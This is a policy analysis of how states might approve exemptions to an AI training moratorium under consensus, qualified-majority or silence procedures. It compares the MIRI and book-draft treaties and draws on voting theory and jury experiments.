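# Consensus, Qualified-Majority and Silence Procedures for Approving Exemptions to an AI Training Moratorium

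## What would states be approving, and by which rules could they decide?

A moratorium on AI training is a proposed agreement among states to halt the training of AI systems above a set amount of computation. Even its supporters would want some large runs to go ahead, for safety testing or medicine, so the proposal includes exemptions, which permit a run or class of runs that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. States would have to grant these exemptions jointly. Useful work may never start if any one state can refuse, but the moratorium may have little practical effect if requests are approved whenever no state objects. Export-control groups, parties to environmental treaties and UN sanctions committees have chosen rules for comparable decisions, and their records are the main evidence on how each rule works in practice.

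No moratorium of this kind is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist. MIRI is a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In September 2026 leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre welcomed the calls in *Statement* (2026), published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, but wanted practical solutions to follow. Later that month six American companies signed a White House accord on AI, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

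### What a request would cover

A training run is the process in which computers adjust an AI system's parameters, the numbers that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Scher and colleagues define it broadly to include later adjustment of a finished model as well as the first round of training. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

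The MIRI draft would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about two years to reach that cap. Large developers passed it some time ago. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the cap.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a new system will be able to do. The cap is on computation instead because developers can estimate it in advance and inspectors with access to the chips can check it. But computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run just under the cap could produce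 a system that would require nine times the capped amount of computation today.

The computation count also doesn't reflect a model's purpose. A model that reads medical scans and a general-purpose model with dangerous skills can use the same amount of computation. Exemptions are a way to correct for this.

Under the resulting scheme, small training runs need no permission. Runs in a monitored band below the cap must be reported and approved before they start. Runs above the cap are illegal unless they have an exemption, which MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes as a route for specialised runs such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes.

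For a run in the monitored band, the MIRI draft would require the developer's state to hand over all training code, supervised access to all training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. A request to exceed the cap would presumably require at least as much. Reviewing this material properly takes specialists, and many governments have few of them. States can judge the specific code when the exemption covers one run, but if they exempt a class of runs, such as all medical models below some higher limit, they approve many runs at once and may never look at the individual ones unless they make that a condition.

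### Four ways to decide

Under consensus, states adopt a decision without a vote if no state present formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses this definition, as Naidu explains in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026). So does the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states. Under its *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006), a state's absence does not count as an objection.

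Unanimity requires every state to say yes, whereas consensus requires only that no state object. This difference can affect whether a decision passes, though people often use the two words interchangeably. In 1999, all the NATO allies knew that Greece was uncomfortable with going to war against Serbia over Kosovo. Unanimity would have required Greece to approve the war, but NATO works by consensus, so Greece could let the decision pass by not objecting. It did so, according to *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

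A consensus decision is weak evidence of support. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student conferences, notes that states may join a consensus and still have reservations about the text. Roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions are adopted by consensus. If thirty governments approved an exemption this way, all of them might strongly support it, or only three might, with the rest not caring enough to object.

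Diplomats have also disagreed about whether one objection is enough to block consensus. At the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text. Mexico replied that the UN had no established definition of consensus and that the conference should adopt the treaty anyway. Several states backed Mexico, and Russia called this a manipulation. The conference president then ruled that one state could block adoption, as DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts. In 2010, the president of the Cancún climate conference had overruled Bolivia's express objection and declared consensus to applause. Consensus is ordinarily read to mean that one objection blocks a decision, but a treaty that relied on it would do well to say so.

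A qualified-majority rule requires more than half the votes, usually two thirds or three quarters, and sometimes also majorities in separate groups of states. The WTO has such a rule for waivers, which are similar to exemptions and release a member from an obligation for a limited time. Members first seek consensus for up to ninety days. If they fail, Naidu explains, three quarters of the members may grant the waiver. The WTO has 166 members, so a waiver needs 125 votes in favour, and 42 members can block it.

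Those 42 can vote no, abstain or stay away with the same effect, because the threshold is a share of all members. If the rule counted only the votes cast, absent states would not count, and a much smaller group could approve or defeat a request. Some bodies, such as the EU, weight votes by population, but one vote per state is the simpler case to consider.

Lockwood Payton (2010) observes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules in their charters, yet many often decide without a vote. If states have a three-quarters rule but never use it, each of them may have a veto in practice.

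Under a silence procedure, a written proposal takes effect at a deadline unless enough states object. UN sanctions committees call it a no-objection procedure. In the OSCE version, the chair proposes the procedure at a meeting and states exactly when the silence period will end. If nobody at the meeting objects, the period begins. During that period, a single written objection, or even a proposed amendment, defeats the decision.

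A silence procedure therefore preserves the veto. In February 2003, NATO's secretary general used one on an American request to begin planning the defence of Turkey. France, Germany and Belgium objected by letter before the deadline, and the request stalled in NATO's main council. A silence procedure does change the effect of inattention, as the table shows for a body of 30 states with one vote each.

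| Rule | Who can stop a proposal | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any one state present, by objecting | The proposal waits until a chair puts it to a meeting; it then passes if those present stay silent |
| Unanimity | Any one state, by voting no, abstaining or staying away | The proposal fails |
| Qualified majority (two thirds of all 30) | Any 11 states, by voting no or not voting | The proposal fails |
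| Silence procedure (one objection is enough) | Any one state, by writing before the deadline | The proposal passes at the deadline |

If a foreign ministry receives an exemption request, has nobody who can read training code and does not respond, it blocks the training run under unanimity but helps to approve it under a silence procedure. Its legal power to refuse is the same in both cases. Consensus falls in between, because the ministry's silence does not block the run, but somebody still has to convene a meeting and raise the request, and the delegates who attend at least hear it.

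The right-hand column of the table shows the default, which is what happens if states make no decision. The request may fail, it may pass, or the existing position may continue. Drafters choose the default separately from the voting rule, and they can set different defaults within a single document.

The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) set out a silence procedure for the committee that runs sanctions on Haiti and decides on exemptions from them. A proposal circulates, normally for five working days, and passes if no member objects. A member that needs more time can place a hold, which suspends the proposal without rejecting it. After six months, or nine in extraordinary circumstances, the committee treats the proposal as approved unless a member that placed a hold has objected outright.

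Silence approves a proposal under one part of the guidelines, but under another part it defeats some petitions to leave the sanctions list. These petitions fail if the states consulted offer no view within three months and no committee member recommends removal in the month after that.

### How a rule can fail, and what a veto protects

An exemption procedure can fail in two important ways. It can lead to paralysis, where sound requests fail or wait indefinitely because a few states can block them too easily, or to rubber-stamping, where states approve requests without properly examining them.

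A few WTO members can block a request that many others support. In February 2025, 66 members asked to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's rules, and a handful of others blocked it, as Van den Bossche describes in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*. Whether that counts as paralysis depends on whether the request was sound, which members dispute. Approval rates for exemptions will be hard to interpret for the same reason, since a low rate could mean either obstruction or bad requests. Even a high rate may not show that states approve requests too easily, because applicants may hold back those they expect to lose. Distinguishing rubber-stamping from good preparation requires knowing whether anybody read the file, asked questions or attached conditions.

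A silence procedure in which one objection is enough to block a request can lead to both paralysis and rubber-stamping. A hostile state can stop a sound request with a letter, while an unsound request that offends nobody can pass unread. Requiring more objections would make hostile blocking harder without making states more likely to read requests, so adjusting the voting threshold alone would not solve both problems.

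Exemptions also differ from most treaty business in what a veto protects. *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) says that consensus "inherently favours the status quo". When states negotiate a new restriction, the status quo is freedom to act, so an objector preserves that freedom. The three states that objected to the Arms Trade Treaty, for example, held off new limits on the arms trade until the General Assembly adopted the text by vote a few days later. Once a moratorium is in force, the restriction is the status quo, so a state that vetoes an exemption keeps the cap in place for everyone.

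Now suppose some states propose lowering the moratorium's cap tenfold because algorithms have improved. Under consensus, a single objector could block the change and keep training runs between the proposed limit and the current one legal. Requiring consensus for both exemptions and new restrictions would therefore make the moratorium as hard to tighten as to loosen. States that cared most about safety might want consensus for exemptions and an easier rule for new restrictions. A veto on exemptions is much less open to the common complaint that consensus lets the least willing state hold back everyone else, at least for anyone who thinks the cap is in the right place.

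The objection to vetoes still has some force. A state can veto a rival's medical project for commercial reasons, or trade its consent for an unrelated concession, and use the cap as a respectable excuse. Vetoes can also block safety research. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the moratorium only after AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a years-long record of success. If some of that research needs runs above the cap, vetoing them could prolong the moratorium.

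The default can also undo the protection that a veto gives. Under a time limit like the Haiti committee's, a state with doubts about an exemption could hold it up for six months, but the exemption would then pass unless the state objected under its own name. Some governments that would leave a request pending may be unwilling to object publicly.

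## What do draft AI treaties say about who must agree to an exemption?

Two draft treaties from people associated with MIRI contain voting rules for exemptions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "book draft") is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The other is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues (the "MIRI draft"). Both drafts set a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a monitored band above 10^22 FLOP, and they share much of their wording, but they differ sharply on who decides on exemptions.

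### Fifteen states or two

Under the book draft, the parties would create an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would hold seats by right. The parties would elect the other ten from across the world's regions for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but an exemption would need two thirds, so the ten elected members could in principle approve a training run that all five permanent members opposed.

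The clause does not specify whether the required two thirds is a share of all Council members or only of those present. If it is a share of all members, an exemption needs 10 votes. If it is a share of those present, 7 votes would be enough when the Council meets with its minimum attendance of ten.

The Executive Council in the MIRI draft starts with two members, the United States and China, who could admit others later. Anything the Council initiates requires consensus, and if the members cannot agree, nothing changes. Exemptions, however, start with the agreement's technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, and each Council member can veto what that body decides. An exemption therefore doesn't need approval from the United States or China, as long as neither vetoes it. The draft sets no deadline for the veto, so it is hard to know when a developer could safely start spending money.

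| Decision | Book draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Run in the monitored band | Goes ahead if the agency does not respond in 30 days, unless it asks for more time | Needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector |
| Exemption from the cap | Two thirds of a 15-state Council | Technical body grants it; either power can veto |
| Change to the cap itself | Simple majority of the Council | Technical body makes it; either power can veto |
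| Amendment to the treaty | Every party accepts it or, with the Council's backing, no party rejects it within 90 days | The United States and China agree |

Under both drafts, the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, may also make an immediate thirty-day change to the thresholds when delay would endanger security.

### A medical model in both systems

Suppose a developer in Germany wants to train a model on scans, genetic data and patient records, and estimates that the run will take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same amount to train DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. On their assumptions about efficiency, a thousand H100 chips could finish the run in about five weeks.

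Under Article IV of the book draft, Germany would take the request to the agency. The thirty-day rule would not help, because it covers only runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The Director-General would probably have to judge the project safe first. The clause lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General deems safe, but a lawyer could argue that this test applies only to the "other activities". The Council would then vote, and if Germany held an elected seat, it could vote for its own developer, since the voting clauses do not require an interested state to abstain. If the exemption passed, the agency would oversee the run.

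If the vote is nine to six, the exemption fails by one vote. But the book draft also lets the Council change the cap by a simple majority, if the Director-General proposes the change and members have first spent 24 hours seeking consensus. The same nine states could then raise the cap to 3 × 10^24 FLOP for everybody. Legalising every model of that size would be easier than exempting one medical model, which the drafters surely did not intend. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any increase in the cap would prevent this.

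Under the MIRI draft, the developer would face more hurdles, but fewer governments would have to agree. Germany would report the run to the Technical Body and give its staff access to the code and data. The code may use only techniques on an approved list, so an unusual design would first require a change to the list. The Technical Body could then grant the exemption, unless the United States or China vetoed it. After that, an American and a Chinese inspector at the German facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft requires their approval for every run above 10^22 FLOP and makes no exception for exempted runs. Either inspector may refuse or require changes.

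Germany has no vote at any of these stages. The Council may invite selected states into its debates and show them sensitive information, but they take no part in the decision.

If neither government vetoes the exemption, it stands, much as it would under a silence procedure without a deadline. Training still requires the inspectors' unanimous approval, so it cannot begin if either inspector does nothing. A government that did not want to be seen vetoing cancer research could let the exemption through and have its inspector keep asking for modifications.

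The developer might try to avoid all this by shrinking the training run to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the cap. Under the book draft, the smaller run would be approved if the agency had not responded after 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, though Germany could appeal to the Director-General or the Council against excessive delay. Under the MIRI draft, the smaller run would need the same two signatures as the larger one, with no time limit. The Technical Body can grant a class of such runs a presumption of approval, but that presumption covers the Technical Body's own approval and doesn't obviously bind the inspectors.

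The thirty-day rule differs from the silence procedures described earlier because the agency's staff are the ones who stay silent, and the states may never hear of the run. If the agency had too few specialists, it could let runs through unread or send extension notices for everything awaiting review. Extensions seem more likely, since sending a notice takes almost no effort. The right of appeal is also weaker than it sounds, because the Director-General runs the office that caused the delay.

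Many medical developers would rather adapt an existing general-purpose model than train one from scratch. Both drafts limit that kind of training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main cap, if the existing model predates the treaty. Neither exemption clause mentions this lower limit, so it's unclear whether an exemption could lift it.

Germany might also want the treaty amended to give it a permanent right to train medical models above the cap. Under the book draft's Article XIV, a third of the parties must first agree to consider an amendment, and every party must then accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, however, it takes effect unless any party rejects it within 90 days, a rule that resembles one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a treaty with 191 parties, like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all 191 governments would have to accept an amendment that the Council had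 not recommended, but none would have to act for a recommended one to take effect.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty by agreeing with each other. They must send the proposal to all parties and explain it. Other states may suggest amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt.

### Who reads the request

The two drafts take almost opposite positions on whether states can see what is in a request. Under the book draft, the agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. The draft applies this restriction to runs in the monitored band and does not specify what a request to exceed the cap must contain or who may read it. If the same restriction applied to those requests, the Council would vote on a medical model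 whose code only the agency's staff had seen.

That would protect patients' data and the developer's trade secrets, but it would weaken the vote. Ten governments could approve the German model because they trust the Director-General, without any of them having looked at it. To strengthen the vote, the drafters could let experts from Council members read the file on site, under the access rules that already bind the agency's staff.

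The MIRI draft requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Those two governments also have the vetoes and the inspectors, so they make the decisions and have the most information. Other parties have no comparable right to the Technical Body's information.

This is uncomfortable for the German developer because its strongest competitors may well be American or Chinese, and it would have to show its methods to both the American and Chinese governments before either allowed it to train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and their draft contains some protections. Staff may look at data only under supervision, inspectors may not take storage devices out of the facility, and the notes say the safeguards should cover personal health information, among other things.

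It is less clear who can get access to the finished model. The Technical Body can demand copies of it, and one article obliges the body to give the two powers everything it receives. Another bars states from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A real treaty would have to settle which article prevails, because a developer might otherwise reasonably fear that applying for an exemption meant handing over the model.

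### The case for two powers, and the case against

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China so much power because the two countries lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and because both would want to check compliance themselves instead of trusting an international agency. They add that a small Council can act quickly. The technical staff can move even faster, because their decisions stand unless a Council member vetoes them. Under the book draft, by contrast, the Council must approve the staff's recommendations.

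Scher and colleagues also argue that consensus makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax it. This is true only while at least one of the two powers wants to keep the cap. If both governments came to want larger models, they could grant each other exemptions, and no other state would have a vote. The book draft is stronger here, since the United States and China hold two of the fifteen seats and would need eight more votes if the whole Council counts. However, it gives the two leading powers much less reason to join, because each would have to accept that other states could approve a rival's run over its objections.

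The two powers could also create the opposite problem by refusing each other's requests, using safety as a pretext. Or they might trade approvals one for one, which would end the deadlock but make the examination a formality. Both outcomes are plausible, and the draft has no outside voter to break a deadlock or question a trade.

Adding members to the Council would make such bargains harder. Scher and colleagues leave its membership to negotiation and expect other strong states to join the agreement only if it serves their interests. But every new member would add another veto over exemptions, so the Council would lose some of the speed that justified its small size.

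A more basic disagreement is about how much harm it does to refuse an exemption. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, but they accept this because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. On that view, a rule that often blocks sound requests, such as one for a medical model, may still be a good one, because wrongly approving a dangerous model could kill everyone. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower, or that a model trained on medical scans is easy to tell apart from a dangerous one, would want fewer vetoes. No voting system can resolve that disagreement, but it decides whose view prevails when states are divided.

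The same problem is worse for safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt plans to have advanced AI systems do alignment research, because the early systems might be misaligned or uncontrollable. Two governments could both support safety research and still disagree about whether a particular training run would reduce the danger or add to it.

The two governments would have very little to build this arrangement on. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues propose following this with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, then secure channels between officials, and only later negotiations on a cap. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) described efforts towards an international agreement as at a very early stage.

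MIRI has kept its draft's decision rules. Its 2026 summary describes the same Council, vetoes and two inspectors, and adds that the Council might never grow beyond the United States and China. It describes the Council as acting by "unanimous consensus", which blurs the distinction between not objecting and voting yes. With only two members the difference is small, but it would matter if one were absent. The version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 has the same abstract as the original. The abstract describes a coalition led by the two powers but does not discuss voting.

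### Relaxing the cap for everyone

Other proposals focus on changing the cap itself, which would affect all developers at once. Finke imagines a treaty among the NATO states and China. A new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap, and the parties would have five years to agree on them. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society.

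Finke would require governments to agree as well as the organisation. Governments will hold different beliefs about the risks, so requiring their agreement guards against conditions that are too lax or too strict. If it seems too unlikely that all of them will agree, Finke suggests that the treaty could name a subset whose agreement is enough, but does not specify which states or how many. A subset consisting of the United States and China would bring the proposal close to the MIRI draft, while a large and varied one would bring it closer to the book draft.

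Finke's time limit also changes the effect of a refusal. The agreement is meant to end after five years. If the parties have not accepted the conditions by then, they may agree to extend it for two more years or to terminate it. Read literally, this would let a government that wanted the cap gone block both the conditions and the extension, then wait for the agreement to end. The MIRI draft has no end date, so a refusal keeps the cap in place. The same consensus rule could therefore help opponents of the cap under Finke's proposal, although it helps supporters under the MIRI draft.

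Finke also considers leaving the judgement to a council of experts. But governments might weigh the risks differently and refuse to sign a treaty that let the experts overrule them. They might more readily let experts judge a narrower question, such as whether researchers have solved a problem that the states agreed on in advance. An exemption procedure could similarly have experts report on whether a medical model's data and design were as narrow as its developer claimed, and let governments decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

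Such a panel would need to be hard to fool. Finke points out that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy any condition for relaxing the cap, whatever its purpose, and that others might work just as hard to keep the cap. An exemption for medicine would give developers a reason to describe their products as medical.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed the same cap of 10^24 FLOP two years before the MIRI draft. The treaty has no exemption clause, so the German developer could not request an exemption and would have to wait for the cap to rise for everyone. The parties would review the cap at least once a year in Geneva, and a future international agency would be responsible for adjusting it. The agency could lift the cap altogether if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level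 and superhuman AI safely.

The treaty has no voting rule for the Geneva meetings or the agency, so the states would still have to negotiate one. It is also unclear what would happen if the meeting and the agency disagreed. Miotti and Wasil would also make the agency responsible for research on very powerful AI. The agency would then judge whether the cap could be lifted while hoping to build what the cap forbids, which is odd for a treaty that is otherwise so strict.

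Some proposals exempt an institution instead of individual runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes several. Under a draft by Tolga Bilge, for example, a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, but nobody could train above 2.5 × 10^25. States would agree to the exemption once, when they sign the treaty. Whoever governs the laboratory would then decide which models to train, so the laboratory's voting rules would matter as much as any exemption clause.

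Scholefield and colleagues reject such an exemption for an international research institute. Their own treaty would let developers train above a threshold if they passed audits of the model, their security and their risk management, so it would not impose a moratorium in the sense used here. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. They could add measures other than computation, which might help a large but narrow medical model.

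The proposal has no rule for settling disagreements among the institutes. Tests that need deep access to a model and a security clearance may be possible only in the country where the developer works, so the institutes might have to accept each other's results without checking them. It is also unclear who would act for China, which had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

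The treaty also leaves the burden of proof unclear. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But states must halt a project only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which shifts the burden to the institutes. If the evidence on the German model were inconclusive, the institutes might be unable to conclude either that it was safe or that it was dangerous. The treaty would need a further clause to settle whether training could continue in the meantime.

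## What do voting models and experiments predict for each rule?

When a group requires more of its members to agree, it decides more slowly but overrules its members less often. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of voting rules on this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They call the harm a member suffers from other people's decisions an external cost, and the time and effort the member spends on reaching decisions a decision-making cost.

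If any one member could act for the whole group, external costs would be at their highest and decision-making costs would be close to zero. Raising the required majority makes it harder to overrule a member, and unanimity makes it impossible. But a member whose consent is required can hold out for a better deal, so bargaining takes longer. In their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock accept that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision-making costs mattered. A member that wanted the lowest total of the two costs would usually choose a rule between one-member action and unanimity, and might choose different majorities for different subjects.

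In these models, a member chooses the voting rule without knowing which side of future disputes it will be on. Governments negotiating a moratorium would already know a good deal about which side they would be on. The United States and China would expect to apply for exemptions often, while a state with no AI industry would mostly be judging other states' requests and would have more reason to want a veto.

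The theory also treats unanimity as free of external costs, because a member can block any change that would hurt it. That holds only if keeping the status quo hurts nobody, but refusing to exempt a sound medical model hurts patients. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, reply to a similar objection by arguing that if a project does more good than harm, its supporters could in principle compensate the losers and win everyone's consent. A government with a commercial objection might well accept compensation, but it is much harder to compensate one that thinks the model could escape human control.

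### Ten states and one file

Suppose ten states must decide on a request. A request is sound if the states would approve it with full information, and unsound if they would refuse it. A state that reviews the file approves a sound request with probability 0.95 and an unsound one with probability 0.30. These figures are invented. The example also assumes that the states judge independently, and its results depend heavily on that assumption.

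Under consensus, if all ten states review the file and object whenever they find it inadequate, the request passes with probability p^n, where p is the chance that one state approves and n is the number of states. A sound request passes with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and an unsound one with a probability of about six in a million.

If seven of the ten states are enough to approve a request, its chance of approval is the sum, for j from 7 to 10, of C(10, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(10 − j), where p is each state's chance of approving and C(10, j) is the number of ways to pick j states out of ten. Sound requests pass 99.9% of the time and unsound ones 1.1%.

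Under a silence procedure, a state objects only if it reviews the file and dislikes what it finds. If each state reviews the file with probability r, it objects with probability r(1 − p), and the request passes with probability (1 − r(1 − p))^n.

| Rule | Sound requests that pass | Unsound requests that pass | Sound requests that pass if one of the ten always objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, every state reviews | 60% | 0.0006% | 0% |
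| Seven of ten, every state reviews | 99.9% | 1.1% | 99% |
| Silence, each state reviews with probability 0.3 | 86% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Silence, each state reviews with probability 0.1 | 95% | 48% | 0% |

The silence procedure approves more sound requests than consensus here, but only because some states that would have objected by mistake never open the file. States that don't read the file also let unsound requests through, much as a UN committee let through overpriced contracts for Iraq.

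If every state reviewed the request, the silence formula would reduce to p^n, the formula for consensus, so in this model the two rules differ only in how many states review. A meeting helps only if it makes governments more likely to prepare.

If one state objects to every request, none pass under consensus or silence procedures. Russia has been accused of objecting to all new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group. Under a rule requiring seven of ten states to approve, 99% of sound requests still pass with one constant objector among the ten, 94% with two and 70% with three, but none pass with four.

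The qualified majority's strong results so far depend partly on every state reading the file. Suppose instead that each state reads it with probability 0.3, as in the third row of the table, and that states that haven't read it don't vote. Sound requests then reach seven approvals less than 1% of the time. If the states that haven't read the file vote yes out of habit, nearly all sound requests pass, but so do 86% of unsound ones, about nine times as many as under silence with the same amount of reading. This is because it takes four alert states to stop an unsound request under the seven-of-ten rule, while one is enough under silence.

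A qualified majority therefore protects well against a hostile state but poorly against inattention. Any clause requiring states to review exemption requests may matter as much as the voting rule.

### When states don't judge independently

Real governments follow allies, share intelligence and read the same reports. If the ten states form two blocs of five, and each bloc copies the vote of one lead reviewer, seven approvals require both blocs, as does consensus. Either rule then passes 90% of sound requests and 9% of unsound ones. Consensus becomes much less obstructive, while the qualified majority loses most of its advantage and approves eight times as many unsound requests as before.

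If all ten voters copied a single reviewer, any threshold would approve 95% of sound requests and 30% of unsound ones, so the voting rule would make no difference. Something close to this could happen under the book draft if Council members who had not seen the code all relied on the Director-General's assessment.

States can vote as a bloc because of shared interests as well as shared readings of the evidence. Four allied states that agree to reject all of a rival's requests can block them under a seven-vote rule, just as one state can under consensus.

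### Which mistake is worse?

An exemption committee can refuse a sound request or approve an unsound one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how organisations combine the judgements of people who make both kinds of error. The formula for committees used above comes from *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988). For a committee of fixed size, requiring more approvals always reduces the number of unsound requests approved and increases the number of sound ones refused. The right threshold therefore depends on how common each kind of request is and how serious each mistake is.

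Their condition for the best threshold is easier to follow if we treat the number of approvals as evidence about which kind of request the states are voting on. The table shows, for the ten independent states, how much more likely each number is for one kind of request than for the other.

| Approvals out of ten | How many times likelier this count is for a sound request than for an unsound one |
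|---|---|
| 6 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 52 |
| 9 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 101,000 |

If sound and unsound requests are equally common, the states should approve a request whenever the figure in the right-hand column exceeds the harm of a wrong approval divided by the benefit of a right one. When the harm and benefit are about equal, the best rule is to require seven approvals. Requiring all ten is best only if a wrong approval does at least 2,300 times as much harm as a right one does good. If it does more than 101,000 times as much, the states should refuse even a request that all ten favor.

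These numbers help explain the disagreement about MIRI's vetoes. Someone who thinks an unsound exemption carries even a small chance of human extinction could easily put the ratio above 2,300, and would then find a rule that blocks 40% of sound requests worth accepting. For a medical model that could at worst waste money and give bad diagnoses, requiring more than eight votes would be hard to justify.

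However, the high figures depend on ten independent judgements. With the two blocs, joint approval is only ten times as likely for a sound request as for an unsound one. If a wrong approval would do more than ten times as much harm as a right one does good, no voting rule makes approval safe on that evidence. A treaty concerned with extreme risks would gain much more from having reviewers work independently than from raising the voting threshold.

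Separate reviews take a lot of effort, which is central to Sah and Stiglitz's analysis. If they took none, a group could keep adding reviewers until it made no mistakes. A hierarchy saves effort by sending a project to the next reviewer only if the one below has approved it. A ten-level hierarchy accepts the same projects as a ten-member committee that requires unanimity, but it drops most bad ones early. With the approval rates used here, an unsound request would occupy an average of 1.4 reviewers instead of ten, and a sound one would occupy eight. The hierarchy is slower, though, because its reviewers work one after another. The MIRI draft has a somewhat similar structure, with technical staff first, then two governments that may veto, then two inspectors.

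### Can a veto make reviewers careless?

So far we have assumed that each state votes according to its own reading of the file. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why a voter might not do so, using the example of a jury that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. A juror who privately leans towards innocence may therefore reason that, if their vote matters, the other eleven have seen evidence of guilt, and so vote guilty too. If enough jurors reason this way, a jury that must be unanimous can convict innocent people more often than one that decides by majority.

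The same argument applies to exemptions, with approval in place of conviction. A government whose experts review a request unfavourably might think that its objection matters only if the other nine states approve. If those states all voted honestly, their nine approvals would multiply the odds that the request is sound by 32,000, while the government's own adverse review would divide them by 14. That leaves odds of about 2,300 to one in favour of the request, so the government does not object.

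The other nine states can reason in the same way, which makes their approvals less informative and limits how often a state will ignore its own adverse review. If half of all requests are unsound, and approving an unsound request is as bad as rejecting a sound one, each state ignores 62% of its adverse reviews in the symmetric equilibrium, where all states behave the same way and none would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Unanimity then approves 82% of sound requests and 4.4% of unsound ones. A seven-of-ten rule with honest voting approves more of the sound requests and fewer of the unsound ones.

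Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They gave subjects private information about whether a defendant was guilty, placed them in juries of three or six, and varied whether conviction needed a majority or unanimity. Some juries could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, many subjects voted to convict even when their own information pointed towards innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

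Contrary to the prediction, however, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Unanimous juries of three convicted 19% of innocent defendants and juries of six convicted 3%, although theory predicts that larger unanimous juries convict the innocent more often. Guarnaschelli and colleagues accounted for both the votes and the verdicts with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one accidental vote to acquit is enough to free the defendant, so mistakes protect both innocent and guilty defendants.

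For exemptions, this suggests that a veto would still stop most unsound requests even if some governments relied on the others, but it would also stop sound requests whenever one ministry misread a file. The experiment is better evidence of how people react to a voting rule than of error rates among states, which would depend on the quality of their experts.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication between jurors, or the possibility of a mistrial, to the simplest jury model. It derives general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. Governments' diplomats can also talk before they decide, and an unsuccessful applicant can usually reapply with a better file, which works somewhat like a mistrial. In laboratory experiments, subjects who could exchange messages were also more truthful under unanimity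 than under majority rule, perhaps because a majority vote lets each person leave the responsibility to others.

All of this assumes that the voters want the same thing, as jurors are supposed to want the right verdict. A government that wants to hold back a competitor doesn't need to infer anything from the other nine votes.

A silence procedure also changes what a government can infer from other states' behavior. If each state reviews a request with probability 0.1, the silence of nine others makes the request only 1.8 times more likely to be sound, which is far too little to outweigh one unfavorable review. A government that knew how rarely the others review requests would object, but one that didn't know might mistake their silence for approval and fail to object.

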